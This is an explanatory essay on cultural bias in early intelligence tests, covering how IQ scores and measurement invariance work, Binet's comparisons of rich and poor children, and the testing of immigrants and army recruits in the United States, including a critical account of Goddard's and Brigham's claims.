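# Cultural bias in early intelligence tests, and whether verbal ability reflects education or intelligence

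## Intelligence tests and the meanings of bias

An intelligence test is a set of tasks that psychologists use to try to measure general mental ability. Schools, armies, clinics and courts have used such tests since the French psychologist Alfred Binet published his first scale in 1905. Almost from the start, examiners noticed that children and adults from well-off, schooled, Western homes scored higher, and that their advantage was often largest on tasks involving language. This raised the question of whether a person who can define more words than another is more intelligent or better taught. Many psychologists concluded that word tests measure education and that wordless puzzles come closer to measuring intelligence. Others replied that vocabulary is among the best single signs of intelligence, or that no test is free of culture. The same argument has returned since researchers began giving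 human tests to AI systems.

### How a score is made

Testers call a single question or task an item. They can interpret a count of correct items only by comparing it with norms, the results of a reference group.

Binet's reference groups were children of different ages. He sorted his tasks by the age at which most children could do them, and he gave each child a mental age, the age at which children typically performed as that child did. Crump (2021), in *Intelligence Testing*, quotes one of Binet's own examples. Each year of age has five tasks, so each pass is worth a fifth of a year. An eight-year-old passes all the tasks for age six, two for seven, three for eight, two for nine and one for ten. The eight passes beyond the six-year level add 1.6 years, so the child's mental age is 7.6. Binet added that the fraction varied from one examination to the next and did not deserve absolute confidence.

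The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Binet's eight-year-old would have an IQ of 7.6 / 8 × 100 = 95. The ratio works fairly well for children but badly for adults because, as Macmillan's *Intelligent Thinking* explains, mental growth levels off while age keeps increasing. A person whose mental age stopped rising at 16 could have an IQ of 100 at 16 and 50 at 32 without losing any mental ability.

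The American psychologist David Wechsler gave up the division. According to New World Encyclopedia's *David Wechsler*, he set the average at 100 and added or subtracted 15 points for each standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Suppose people of a certain age get 40 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A woman of that age who gets 46 right is 6 items, or 0.75 of a standard deviation, above the average, so her IQ is 100 + 0.75 × 15, or about 111. Roughly 2% of people score above 130, according to eCampusOntario's *Measuring Intelligence*.

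A modern IQ is therefore a position within a reference group, so it depends on who is in the group. Lewis Terman of Stanford University, who published a famous American revision of Binet's scale in 1916, based his norms for children on about 1,000 schoolchildren and left out the foreign-born. The current Wechsler scale for adults, the WAIS-5, has norms from 2,020 people, of whom 61.8% were white, 15.4% Hispanic and 12.2% African American, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the Numbers* (2025). A broader sample makes the average more representative, but it doesn't ensure that a given question works the same way for everyone in the sample.

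### Verbal and nonverbal parts

Wechsler built his scales out of subtests, each with one kind of task, and for decades he and his successors sorted these into a verbal part and a nonverbal or "performance" part. *Do Depressive Traits and Hostility Predict Age-Related Decline in General Intelligence?*, a Danish study of ageing, lists eleven subtests in the original adult scale. Six were verbal: vocabulary, general information, similarities, comprehension, arithmetic and digit span. The other five, which made up the performance part, were block design, object assembly, picture arrangement, picture completion and digit-symbol.

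Real test items are confidential, so the examples here are invented. A verbal item might ask "What does *reluctant* mean?" or "In what way are a bridge and a ladder alike?" A nonverbal item might show a grid of three rows and three columns. The top row has circles containing one, two and three dots, and the middle row has squares with the same pattern of dots. The bottom row has a triangle with one dot, a triangle with two dots and an empty space, and the test taker picks the missing drawing from five choices. The test taker can answer without speaking, but it helps to have seen grids that are read in rows.

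Psychologists often describe the contrast with two terms from Raymond Cattell's theory of how reasoning power turns into knowledge. Crystallised ability is skill and knowledge gained through learning, such as vocabulary. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve new problems that depend little on specific prior learning. The terms do not exactly match the verbal and nonverbal categories. For example, digit span, in which people repeat strings of numbers, was in Wechsler's verbal part but has little to do with stored knowledge. In place of the two-way split, the WAIS-5 has five scores: verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. Pearson counts ten primary subtests, seven of which count towards the overall score, the Full Scale IQ.

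There is decent evidence that verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning are different abilities, because scores on them peak at different ages. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared age groups among 1,660 adults from the WAIS-5 norm sample. Verbal comprehension was highest at ages 45 to 54, and fluid reasoning at 20 to 24. The study weighted the results so that differences in education between generations would not drive the pattern, although people born decades apart differ in more than their years at school.

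Even so, scores on different subtests tend to rise together. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores do this, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means they rise in perfect step and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. *A cross-cultural comparison between South African and British students* (Cockcroft, Alloway and colleagues, 2015) reports the scores of 349 students in Britain on 13 subtests of an earlier edition. Vocabulary correlated 0.71 with similarities, 0.31 with matrix reasoning (puzzles like the grid above) and 0.10 with digit span. Every pair of subtests had a positive correlation, though some were barely above zero. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of this tendency for people who are good at one mental task to be good at others. A subtest that correlates strongly with the rest has a high "loading" on g.

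Psychologists disagree about what g is, and accounts differ even on what Wechsler thought of it. New World Encyclopedia says he rejected the idea of a global intelligence, while Winter and colleagues count him among its proponents, which fits better with a test that gives a single overall IQ. g summarizes correlations between test scores but doesn't identify their cause, which could include schooling. Good schools could teach children words and also accustom them to puzzles, raising both scores together.

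### Three claims under one word

People who call a test biased may mean that groups differ in their average scores, that the content is more familiar to one group than to another, or that the same score means different things in different groups. These claims are logically separate, and much of the dispute over intelligence tests comes from confusing them.

Almost all test specialists refuse to treat a gap in average scores as bias. When critics asked the University of California to stop using admissions tests, the profession replied in the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019). The Council compared criticising tests for such gaps to blaming a thermometer for global warming. It cited the profession's own standards, under which a gap calls for "heightened scrutiny" of the test but is not in itself a sign of unfairness.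 The standards are right on this point, but the thermometer comparison assumes that the test measures accurately, which is the point in dispute. The Council itself attributes the gaps to unequal education. This is a fair defence of an admissions test, whose purpose is to record how well prepared students are, but it would be an awkward defence of an intelligence test if the examiner wanted to know about ability apart from schooling.

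It is easier to spot unfamiliar content in a test than to predict how it will affect scores. The South African edition of the Wechsler scale replaces the British edition's "pounds" with "rands" and "soft drinks" with "cool drinks", and changes four vocabulary items and five general-knowledge items. Cockcroft and colleagues report that these changes made very little difference to scores in the South African standardisation. Other items look equivalent but work quite differently. Borsboom's *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (2006) discusses a short test of mental functioning in which patients repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish version is a literal translation that is much easier to say, so Spanish speakers do better on it, and checking the test for foreign-looking words would not reveal this bias.

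### When the same score means different things

The claim about meaning has an exact form, which psychologists call measurement invariance: people of equal ability have the same chance of each score whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(X | ability, group) = P(X | ability)

where X is the score on an item or a test, P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". Once a person's ability is known, learning which group the person belongs to should not change the prediction. Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, compares this to an instrument for measuring perimeters. If it overestimates rectangles and gets circles right, then a circle and a rectangle with the same true perimeter receive different readings, and nobody can interpret a reading without knowing the shape.

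Suppose two ten-year-olds, Anna and Maya, reason equally well. An examiner asks both, "A sleigh is to snow as a canoe is to what?" Anna answers "water", but Maya doesn't know the word *sleigh* and gets it wrong. Suppose also that children of their ability answer correctly 80% of the time if they know the word and 20% of the time, by guessing, if they don't. Everyone in Anna's group knows the word, but only half of Maya's group does. At this level of ability, the chance of a correct answer is therefore 0.8 in Anna's group and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 in Maya's, so the equation fails. Eight such items would lower the average score of Maya's group by 2.4 correct answers. With a standard deviation of 8 items, as in the conversion above, that is a gap of 4.5 IQ points between children who reason equally well.

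A gap in averages cannot reveal whether this is happening. Imagine an item and two groups, each a mixture of strong and weak reasoners:

| Item | Group | Strong reasoners in group | Chance correct if strong | Chance correct if weak | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | A | 70% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 68% |
| Unbiased | B | 30% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 52% |
| Biased against B | A | 30% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 52% |
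| Biased against B | B | 70% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 52% |

The groups differ by 16 points on the unbiased item, entirely because group A has more strong reasoners. They score the same on the biased item because the bias hides that group B has more strong reasoners. Wells uses "impact" for a real difference in ability between groups, and "differential item functioning" for an item that works differently in people of the same ability.

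Biased items can also offset each other. In data that Borsboom discusses, five research teams looked for bias between English-speaking and Spanish-speaking patients. All five found that naming the season, the state and the city was easier for English speakers, and that repeating a phrase was easier for Spanish speakers. The two effects cancelled, so the total score was almost unbiased, and removing the four items might have made it less fair.

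Researchers cannot observe ability directly, so they usually match people from different groups on their total score, or on an ability that a statistical model estimates from their answers, and then look for items on which the matched people still differ. This method finds items that behave differently from the rest. But if every item is harder for one group by the same amount, the total is off by that amount too, and the matched people look alike. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that studies relying only on observed scores cannot in general establish either bias or its absence. Borsboom also points out that exact equality between groups is so unlikely that a large enough sample will show bias in practically every item. Researchers therefore need to consider how large the bias is compared with the difference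 they want to interpret.

According to the survey of earlier work in *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, well-known intelligence tests pass, partly pass or fail these checks, depending on the test and on whether the groups differ by ethnicity, sex or age.

The study by Cockcroft and colleagues is a clear example of a failed invariance check. It compared British students, all monolingual English speakers, with 107 black South African students from the country's poorer state schools, who spoke four languages on average. The mean Full Scale IQ was 107 for the British group and 93 for the South African group. The verbal means were 112 and 94, and the nonverbal means were 99 and 94. The groups were level on matrix reasoning, and the South Africans scored higher on the speed subtests. Because the invariance check failed, the 14-point gap cannot be interpreted as a difference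 in intelligence. The paper suggests that the subtests with level scores are the least culturally biased, but this inference is weaker than it looks, since equal averages are as compatible with bias as unequal ones. Both groups were also university students, already selected by two different admissions systems.

Schooling can also distort comparisons within a single group. Borsboom suspects that the item "What state are we in?" depends partly on education. If so, a less educated Spanish speaker will score lower on it than a better educated Spanish speaker of the same mental ability.

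All of this assumes that someone has decided what "ability" means in the equation. That is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. The sleigh question is fair to Anna and Maya as a test of English vocabulary, because Maya does know fewer of the words. It is biased when an examiner uses her answer to measure how well she reasons.

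## Binet's comparison of rich and poor children in Paris and Brussels, 1905 to 1911

In October 1904 the French education minister set up a commission on children who could not follow ordinary lessons. It decided that no child should enter a special class without an examination, but it left open how to examine them. Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon, a physician, offered a method. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, wrote that it was meant to measure natural intelligence and disregard instruction as far as possible. He wanted his questions to show how well a child judges and reasons. The examiner gave the child nothing to read or write, and Binet dropped many exercises he thought too verbal or too much like school. He believed he had succeeded "completely" in setting aside what the child had learned.

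Binet excluded written schoolwork from his tests more thoroughly than he excluded language. The easiest tasks of 1905 required no words. The child followed a lighted match with the eyes, or chose a piece of chocolate over a block of wood. But *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), the English translation of his papers, shows that the harder tasks included finding rhymes, filling gaps in a text, fitting three words into one sentence and explaining how two abstract terms differ. A child with a small vocabulary would do badly on these, however good the child's judgment.

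### Four ingredients of a score

In 1908 Binet and Simon sorted their tests by age, from three upwards, and tried them on 203 children. Of these, 103 scored exactly at their age level, 44 above it and 56 below. Binet later explained that he had picked pupils who were in the right class for their age, which partly accounts for this tidy result. It also meant that children had to be keeping up at school to be included in the reference group, even though the test was meant to disregard schooling.

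In 1908 Binet and Simon also recorded which tests children sometimes passed early. Most children could name the days of the week only at nine, but many six-year-olds at nursery school already knew them because a parent or teacher had taught them. The same was true of colours and months. Children also passed some tests early that seemed to need no teaching, such as putting five weights in order, defining abstract words and interpreting a picture. Binet and Simon thought that these tests depended on intelligence alone. Children could count backwards from 20, recall a passage they had read and build a sentence from given words only at the usual age. No child passed the harder questions about practical situations early, because one unfamiliar expression, such as *prendre parti* (to take a decision), could make a bright child fail.

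From this Binet and Simon concluded that a score depends on four things:

- intelligence "pure and simple";
- knowledge from outside school, which a child can pick up early;
- school learning, which comes at a fixed date;
- language and vocabulary, which come partly from school and partly from the family.

This was a large retreat from the claim of 1905. Binet and Simon still thought the scale was fair to a clever child with little schooling, who could do well at repeating digits, cutting paper or arranging weights. Their best example was Germaine, an eleven-year-old whose family had moved from Paris to the suburb of Levallois-Perret. The local school claimed to be full, but really turned her away because she was so backward. She read haltingly, spelled badly and was about three years behind in her studies, yet the scale put her scarcely a year behind in intelligence. Her case shows that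 the scale could measure something separate from school attainment. It is less clear that this was independent of upbringing, since Binet and Simon themselves remarked on how lively her speech was.

### Forty-three pupils in Brussels

A test of the fourth ingredient came from Belgium. Ovide Decroly, a neurologist and educator, founded a special teaching institute in Brussels in 1901, according to *Jean-Ovide Decroly (1871–1932)*. In 1910 he and his colleague Mlle Degand published the test results of 43 boys and girls at a private school they ran in the city. The pupils did so well that some readers thought the study refuted Binet by showing that his tests were too easy.

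Binet asked the two Belgians for their tables and notes and worked out the mental ages himself. In his last paper on the scale, published in 1911 without Simon, he reported that only one pupil was behind, a child of twelve years and eight months with a mental age of twelve. Twelve pupils were between one and two years ahead, and eleven were more than two. The average lead over Paris primary pupils was a year and a half, which for a nine-year-old would mean an IQ of about 117 by the later formula.

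Decroly (1926) gives slightly different figures in *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?* Of the 45 children in the group, 13 were one year ahead of Paris, 17 were two years ahead and 9 were three years ahead. If the other six were level with Paris, the average lead is 1.6 years. The two accounts therefore differ on individual children but give almost the same average for the group.

Binet suspected that Decroly and Degand had marked a little generously, but not enough to explain so large a lead. He thought the main causes were the pupils' homes and their teaching. The parents were well-known doctors, university professors and lawyers, and each class had at most ten children, while a Paris teacher might have 60. He said it would be difficult to tell whether the lead came from heredity or education when both were working together. He was right about this sample, because the professors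 passed on their genes to their children, talked with them at home and chose their school.

### Family talk and school lessons

Binet next divided the tests into those on which the Brussels pupils led by more than their average lead of a year and a half, and those on which they led by less. Beside each test he wrote the aptitude he thought it required.

| Aptitude, according to Binet | Lead above a year and a half | Lead below a year and a half |
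|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or with another aptitude | Describing and interpreting pictures; comparing two objects from memory; finding what is missing in a picture; defining abstract words; saying 60 words in three minutes; criticising absurd sentences | Putting three words into one sentence; finding rhymes |
| Home training | Counting 13 coins; naming four colours; naming the days; naming the months | |
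| Attention | Repeating five digits; repeating a long sentence; arranging weights | |
| School exercises | | Reading; copying a sentence; dictation; counting backwards; copying a diamond; giving change |
| Practical life | Recognising coins | Counting nine coins (or home training) |
| Judgment | | Solving a problem from several facts |

Binet counted six language tests, four tests of home training and three of attention in which the richer pupils had a large lead. He apparently treated the two picture tasks as one language test. The richer pupils were also ahead in schoolwork, but by less, and he thought this might be because their parents had been in no hurry to push them or send them to school.

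Binet was confident that rich children did better on the language tests because they heard more correct and more expressive speech at home. Their verbal superiority, he wrote, "must certainly come from the family life." He had also watched children struggle to say what they understood. One of his absurd sentences described a railway accident that was not serious because only 48 people had died. The only sign that many children saw the absurdity was their expression, their tone of voice, or the way they repeated the sentence. An examiner who marked only their words might have failed some of them.

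"Education" had thus come to mean either classroom teaching or years of listening to and talking with well-read adults. In Binet's explanation, verbal scores depend heavily on education at home and much less on school lessons. This distinction matters when correcting scores for education, because two children who spent the same number of years in the same classroom may still have had very different educations in language.

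The two columns support this explanation less strongly than Binet thought. He warned that his labels were only suppositions, and several are debatable. He classed naming colours, days and months as "home training", but it is also vocabulary, which would strengthen his case. Rhyming and sentence-building, however, are plainly verbal, and the richer children's small lead on them weakens it.

Part of the pattern may also reflect how early children can pass each test. In 1908, ordinary Paris children had sometimes passed the tests of colours, days, months, weights, abstract definitions and picture interpretation ahead of the expected age, and the lead here is large on all six. They had passed counting backwards, reading and building sentences at the expected age, and the lead is small on all three. Almost any group of advanced children, rich or poor, would produce a similar pattern, since few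 children can take dictation before someone has taught them to write.

The Brussels results also raise a doubt about the tests that Binet and Simon had attributed to intelligence alone. The pupils' lead was especially large on arranging weights, defining abstract words and interpreting pictures. These children may have had more natural intelligence, or the tests may have depended on upbringing more than Binet and Simon had allowed in their 1908 paper, and Binet's figures are consistent with either explanation. In 1911 he classed the three tests under attention, language, and intelligence with language, but did not comment on the change.

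Later studies mostly supported his view about language. Decroly describes how the German psychologist William Stern and his students compared 150 pupils from preparatory schools and a public elementary school in Breslau in 1912. The elementary pupils aged seven and nine were about half a year behind, and Stern judged the gap widest on the verbal tests. Cyril Burt, who revised the scale for London, also found that better-off children did best on tests that depended on language. But G. and A. Schober, who gave a different set of tests to 60 children aged four to eight, found larger class differences in perception and association than in vocabulary.

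### Rich and poor children in Paris

If family life produced the lead, it should also appear among Paris children. Binet first went back to old records in which he had noted the circumstances of each pupil at schools in the tenth ward, a poor but not destitute district. He found no appreciable difference between the poorest children and those who were comfortably off.

Binet thought he might have recorded the children's circumstances carelessly, so he turned to M. Morlé, a school director who had tested 50 of his own pupils. Morlé placed each family in one of four classes, from "indigence" to "ease". Again there was no difference between the classes, with children of superior intelligence as numerous in the poorest as in the most comfortable.

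Binet suggested that the social differences inside one primary school were too slight to matter. Some parents earned a good living but came home late and saw little of their children, and all the pupils had the same lessons. These are reasonable guesses, but they make his theory hard to test, because he could attribute a gap to the home and explain the absence of one by saying that the homes were too similar or that the school had evened things out. Decroly reports another possibility from a writer named Karstadt, that the abler children of better-off families left the public elementary schools for schools that prepared them for secondary education. Comparing the weaker ones who stayed with their poorer classmates would then hide a difference that existed in the wider population.

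Comparisons between schools gave a different result. Mme Thévenot, who ran a small boys' school in a fairly rich commercial quarter of Paris, tested 18 pupils, nearly all aged eight. None was behind, and the average lead was 1.7 years, slightly more than in Brussels. Several of the boys were born abroad. Binet noted that they were also in a small class and had had a very good teacher the year before, so the causes of her result were as hard to separate as those of Decroly's.

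In 1910, Katherine Johnston of the University of Sheffield tested 200 English schoolchildren whose families ranged from professional to very poor. Binet recalculated her results and found 55 children above their level, 42 at it and 49 below. He used this rough balance to answer critics who called the tests too easy, but he regretted that she had averaged rich and poor together. Decroly later reported the groups separately. Johnston's elementary pupils matched those of Paris, and the children of an upper-class school surpassed them.

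Binet then asked Morlé for a more careful comparison. Morlé took 30 children from his own school, one of the poorest in Paris, and 30 of the same ages from a primary school where the families were comfortably off. He tested both groups himself and avoided learning how well the pupils were doing in class.

| Mental level | Poor school | Better-off school |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ahead | 1 | 6 |
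| One year ahead | 4 | 10 |
| At age | 13 | 10 |
| One year behind | 11 | 3 |
| Two years behind | 1 | 1 |

In the poor school, the leads add up to 6 years and the lags to 13, so the children were on average 7/30 of a year behind, or about a quarter of a year. In the better-off school, the leads add up to 22 years and the lags to 5, so the children were on average 17/30 of a year ahead, or a little over half a year. The gap is 0.8 of a year, which Binet gave as about three quarters. The groups are small, so if we treat them as random samples, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3 years.

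This is the best of Binet's comparisons, because one examiner, Morlé, tested both groups and both schools were ordinary primary schools. But Morlé knew which group he was testing, and he directed the poor school. The better-off pupils were also about half a year ahead in their schoolwork, so the comparison could not show whether their homes or their lessons had put them ahead on the tests. It does show that lenient marking or an unusual private school cannot explain the whole Brussels lead.

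### What Binet changed and what he kept

In his 1911 revision, Binet removed tests for three reasons. He dropped some because they depended on facts a child learns from parents or friends: giving one's age, counting one's fingers and reciting the days of the week. He dropped reading for recall, copying written words and taking dictation because they were too much like school. He also dropped repeating a sixteen-syllable sentence because it duplicated an easier test.

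None of these changes came from the comparison of social classes. Binet wrote that Decroly and Degand's results "cannot lead us to change the tests", because the tests had seemed easy only to children whose intellectual level was "that of the rich". He could reasonably say that a gap in scores alone does not prove a test faulty. But his argument is circular, because it treats the higher scores as higher intelligence and then uses that intelligence to explain the scores. His own fourth ingredient gave him a reason to check whether part of the rich children's lead was only in language.

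The revision may even have helped well-off children slightly. Binet dropped reading, copying and dictation, on which the Brussels pupils had a small lead, but only one test on which they had a large lead, the days of the week. Naming colours and months stayed in the scale, although he attributed both to home training in the same paper. Defining abstract words, criticising absurd sentences and producing 60 words in three minutes also stayed.

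In the picture test, a child of three typically names things in the picture ("a man, a cart"), a child of seven describes what is happening, and an older child interprets it, saying for example that the man is a prisoner. Binet and Simon wrote in their manual for examiners, *La mesure du développement de l'intelligence chez les jeunes enfants*, that if they could keep only one test, they would choose this one. The Brussels pupils had a large lead on it, and Binet thought it required language as well as intelligence.

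The American psychologist F. Kuhlmann, who had tested a thousand children with the 1908 scale, objected on other grounds. In *Book Reviews*, he called the revision somewhat premature because the new tests had hardly more data behind them than the old ones, though he thought the new list better on the whole. Binet's main table of results rests on an average of only 20 children for each age, from two schools in one ward of Paris. He called the table a norm and told other investigators to consider social conditions if their results differed. If he had built it from Mme Thévenot's pupils, an average child in the tenth ward would have been well over a year behind the norm.

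Binet remained cautious about causes. He noted that poor children were also shorter, lighter and more often behind at school, and he thought that some of these differences were probably acquired and others inborn. He could not tell how much of the intellectual gap was acquired and how much was inborn, because he had no children to study who were born to parents of one class and raised in the other.

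### Later results from Brussels and Russia

Binet died in 1911, and other investigators continued the comparisons. Decroly and two colleagues gave the 1908 tests to 80 children from a public elementary school in Brussels. Decroly reports that they were on average a year behind the children of Paris, which puts them about two and a half years behind his private-school pupils in the same city. The comparison is rough because Decroly never published the public-school data or gave the children's home language, and many working families in Brussels spoke Flemish.

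The widest gap was in Russia. A Dr Schubert found poor children in Moscow two years behind the Paris level, while middle-class children in Petrograd were two years ahead. Decroly took these figures from a book by the German educator Ernst Meumann, and Decroly doesn't say how many children were tested or how the examiners adapted the questions. The four-year gap between the two cities may therefore partly reflect differences in translation and marking. Still, the poorer children did worse, as they did in Paris, Brussels and Sheffield.

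Decroly agreed with Binet that heredity and education both contributed, in proportions that were often hard to define, but he drew a different practical conclusion. Most of Binet's tests were verbal and therefore easier for middle-class children, so Decroly wanted examiners to add tasks such as putting the parts of a picture in order or opening puzzle boxes. He had seen less articulate children with better powers of observation later overtake fluent children who had seemed astonishingly precocious, though he gave no numbers.

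## The testing of immigrants and soldiers in the United States, 1912 to 1930

In 1912, soon after Binet's death, the American psychologist Henry Goddard tried Binet's scale on adults who had just crossed the Atlantic to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour. Goddard had translated the scale into English and directed research at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people judged to have an intellectual disability, who were then called feeble-minded. His staff returned to Ellis Island for two and a half months in 1913.

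On an early visit, Goddard tested a young man through an interpreter and put his mental age at eight. Goddard recorded that the interpreter objected, saying he could not have answered the questions himself when he first came to America, but Goddard held to his diagnosis.

Goddard's main results appeared in 1917, and The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) summarised them on the day of publication. The sample was not random, because government doctors first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and Goddard's staff then removed those who were obviously intelligent. The staff tested 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians from the "average immigrants" who remained, and later dropped eight children from the sample.

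Goddard began with 30 adults whom a psychologist had tested in their own language. (The Survey calls them Russians, but the number matches the Jewish group.) Of the 30, 25 (83%) scored as feeble-minded on the Binet scale. Goddard thought this result too hard to believe on its own, so he made an easier scale from the questions that at least 75% of the immigrants had passed. More than 40% of the Jewish group still failed, and the other groups did about as badly. He suspected that even this scale was too lenient for future citizens.

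One of the questions Goddard had to drop asked for definitions of common objects that went beyond their use, and only 40% passed. The rest said that a table was something to eat on, or that a horse was to ride. Goddard found this shocking, but a man who says that a horse is for riding may know a great deal about horses and not know that the examiner prefers a schoolbook definition, which starts with "an animal".

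Goddard conceded that his percentages did not apply to all immigrants. Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, a textbook caption, repeats three of them (80% of Hungarians, 79% of Italians and 87% of Russians) without describing how he chose his sample. According to The Survey, his visit helped to impress the problem of feeble-mindedness on the government doctors, and deportations for it rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914 compared with the five years before. Two years after the testing, the Vineland staff looked for 50 of the immigrants. They found two and heard news of three more, and all five were apparently doing well.

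### Wooden puzzles and simple sums

The Public Health Service doctors who decided whom to certify as feeble-minded had their own doubts about verbal questions. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the usual intelligence tests required linguistic and cultural knowledge that many immigrants lacked, so intelligent people were classed as "imbeciles". Howard Knox, an assistant surgeon on Ellis Island, therefore collected and devised tests that an examiner could give in mime. In one, the Feature Profile Test, the immigrant assembled a wooden jigsaw of a human head in profile, since Knox could assume that everyone knew where a nose and an ear belong.

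Another test used five small cubes. Linacre (1999), in *Knox's "Cube Imitation" Test*, reprints the instructions. Four cubes stand in a row, and the examiner taps them with the fifth in an order that the immigrant copies. Knox expected a child of four to manage 1-2-3-4, a child of eight 1-3-2-4, and a child of eleven 1-3-4-2-3-1. He reported in 1914 that he had tested over 4,000 suspected defectives in eighteen months and passed all but 400.

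Knox's colleagues also adjusted their questions to each immigrant. Mullan (1917), in *Mental Examination of Immigrants*, describes how doctors on the inspection line might ask a northern Italian girl who seemed to have had some schooling to add 15 and 15, an illiterate man from southern Italy to add 8 and 8, and a Greek woman to add 6 and 6. This roughly gave each group its own norms, though it relied heavily on stereotype. Mullan also thought that an Englishman who answered questions like an Irishman was probably unbalanced.

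A doctor who suspected a mental defect sent the immigrant for further examination. As a rule, doctors certified an immigrant as feeble-minded only after three full examinations, each by a different doctor, and never merely for failing a particular test or having a low mental age. In an example that Mullan called hypothetical but close to the facts, the doctors hold back 40 of 2,500 steerage passengers and certify five, or 0.2%. Goddard, after making his scale easier, classed 40% of his sample as feeble-minded, although these same doctors had already let that group through. His sample lacked the most obviously intelligent immigrants, but that cannot account for a two-hundredfold difference. Most of it must come from what each side counted as feeble-minded.

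Nonverbal tests still lacked a suitable reference group. In a later study of people applying to emigrate from Europe, the Public Health Service surgeon Vonderlehr complained that the available standards came mainly from American schoolchildren. He wrote that examiners had always made some allowance for education and surroundings, but that no one had measured how large it should be.

### The Army Alpha and the Army Beta

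When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the army to test its recruits. *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918) dates the preparation of the first methods to between April and August of that year. Goddard and Terman helped. By early 1919 the army had examined about 1.7 million men, mostly in groups, with two new tests. The Army Alpha was for men who could read English, and the Army Beta was for those who could not or who did very badly on Alpha.

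Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the programme, later reprinted both tests. These items come from Brigham (1923), in *A Study of American Intelligence*:

| Test | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Analogies | Shoe is to foot as hat is to: kitten, head, knife, penny |
| Alpha | Synonyms and antonyms | *Vestige* and *trace*: same or opposite? |
| Alpha | Information | Crisco is a: patent medicine, disinfectant, tooth-paste, food product |
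| Alpha | Number series | 3, 6, 8, 16, 18, 36: write the next two numbers |
| Beta | Number checking | Are 3295017 and 3290517 the same? |
| Beta | Cube analysis | Count the cubes in a drawing of a pile, including those partly hidden |
| Beta | Digit-symbol | Under each digit, copy the symbol that a key pairs with it |
| Beta | Picture completion | Draw what is missing, such as the eye of a fish |

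Other information items asked for the nickname of the Brooklyn baseball team and the city where the Pierce Arrow car was made. Brigham defended them by arguing that intelligent people pick up more general knowledge, and he pointed out that the items separated officers from enlisted men fairly well. That is reasonable evidence about men who grew up with American shops and newspapers, but not about a recruit from Naples, who might have been just as curious but had only a few years to learn about American products and sports.

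In Beta, an examiner stood on a platform with a silent demonstrator and a large blackboard. For the maze test, the examiner traced a path and motioned to the demonstrator to do the same. The demonstrator deliberately ran into a blind alley, and the examiner shook his head and said "no-no" until the demonstrator went back. Orderlies then walked among the recruits, urging them on using only about ten expressions, such as "Do it" and "Hurry up". Each of the seven tests lasted three minutes or less.

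The demonstrations worked for most men. Among 1,047 recruits born in English-speaking countries who took both tests, only 19 scored zero on the mazes, while 284 scored zero on Alpha's analogies. Brigham attributed Alpha's many zeros partly to illiteracy and partly to men not understanding the instructions. The army's psychologists knew that a zero on either test was therefore ambiguous, and they planned to examine the lowest scorers individually.

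Army examiners often had no time to follow the planned testing procedure. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, reviewed the official reports and found that examiners had worked in mess halls, storage buildings and hospitals, sometimes with the recruits sitting on the floor. Camps had different rules for deciding who was literate, so a man's result could depend on where he was tested. Many men who failed Alpha never took Beta, and many who failed Beta never saw a psychologist.

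### Scores, schooling and years in America

Both sides of the later argument relied on figures from the official report of 1921, which Yerkes edited. Test scores rose steeply with schooling. In the group of 1,047, years of schooling correlated 0.75 with Alpha and 0.67 with Beta, according to Brigham. Warne and colleagues calculate from the report's tables that the typical correlations within groups of similar background, such as black recruits from the northern states, were 0.65 for Alpha and 0.55 for Beta.

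Beta scores correlated less with schooling than Alpha scores did, as one would expect of a test without words, but the difference was small. Recruits may have learned skills at school that also helped with solving mazes, using a pencil and reading columns of figures, or boys who were good at such tasks may have stayed at school longer, or both. We can't tell which from the correlation alone.

The report also sorted foreign-born recruits by how long they had lived in the United States. The psychologists converted all results to a "combined scale" from 0 to 25, on which white recruits averaged 13.5 with a standard deviation of 2.9. Men who had been in the country for more than 20 years scored about 2.4 points higher than men who had arrived in the last five. This difference is 0.8 of a standard deviation, or about 12 points on a modern IQ scale. The longest-settled immigrants scored as well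 as men born in America.

There are at least three possible explanations for this. Immigrants may have done better as they learned English and became used to American life. The less successful may have gone home, leaving the abler ones behind, a possibility the 1921 report took seriously. Or the immigrants of the 1890s may have been more intelligent than those of the 1910s. All the men took the tests within about two years of each other, so those who had spent 20 years in America had also arrived in the 1890s, and the effect of time spent in the country cannot be separated from that of period of arrival in these figures.

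### Brigham's case for native ability

Brigham chose the third explanation. He held that the army tests measured inborn intelligence, and that immigrants' intelligence had declined with each new wave as fewer came from northern Europe and more from the south and east. He sorted Europeans into "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" races, following Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race*, and ranked the Nordics highest. He made his own estimates of how much blood of each race every country had, and apologised for doing so as a novice in anthropology.

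Brigham was more careful in his argument about education. He argued that the high correlation between test scores and schooling was the best proof that the tests measured intelligence, because American schools lost their weaker pupils at every stage. Of every 1,000 native-born white recruits who had entered the first grade, 490 reached the eighth, 95 finished high school and 10 finished college. He admitted that he could not say how many had left for lack of money.

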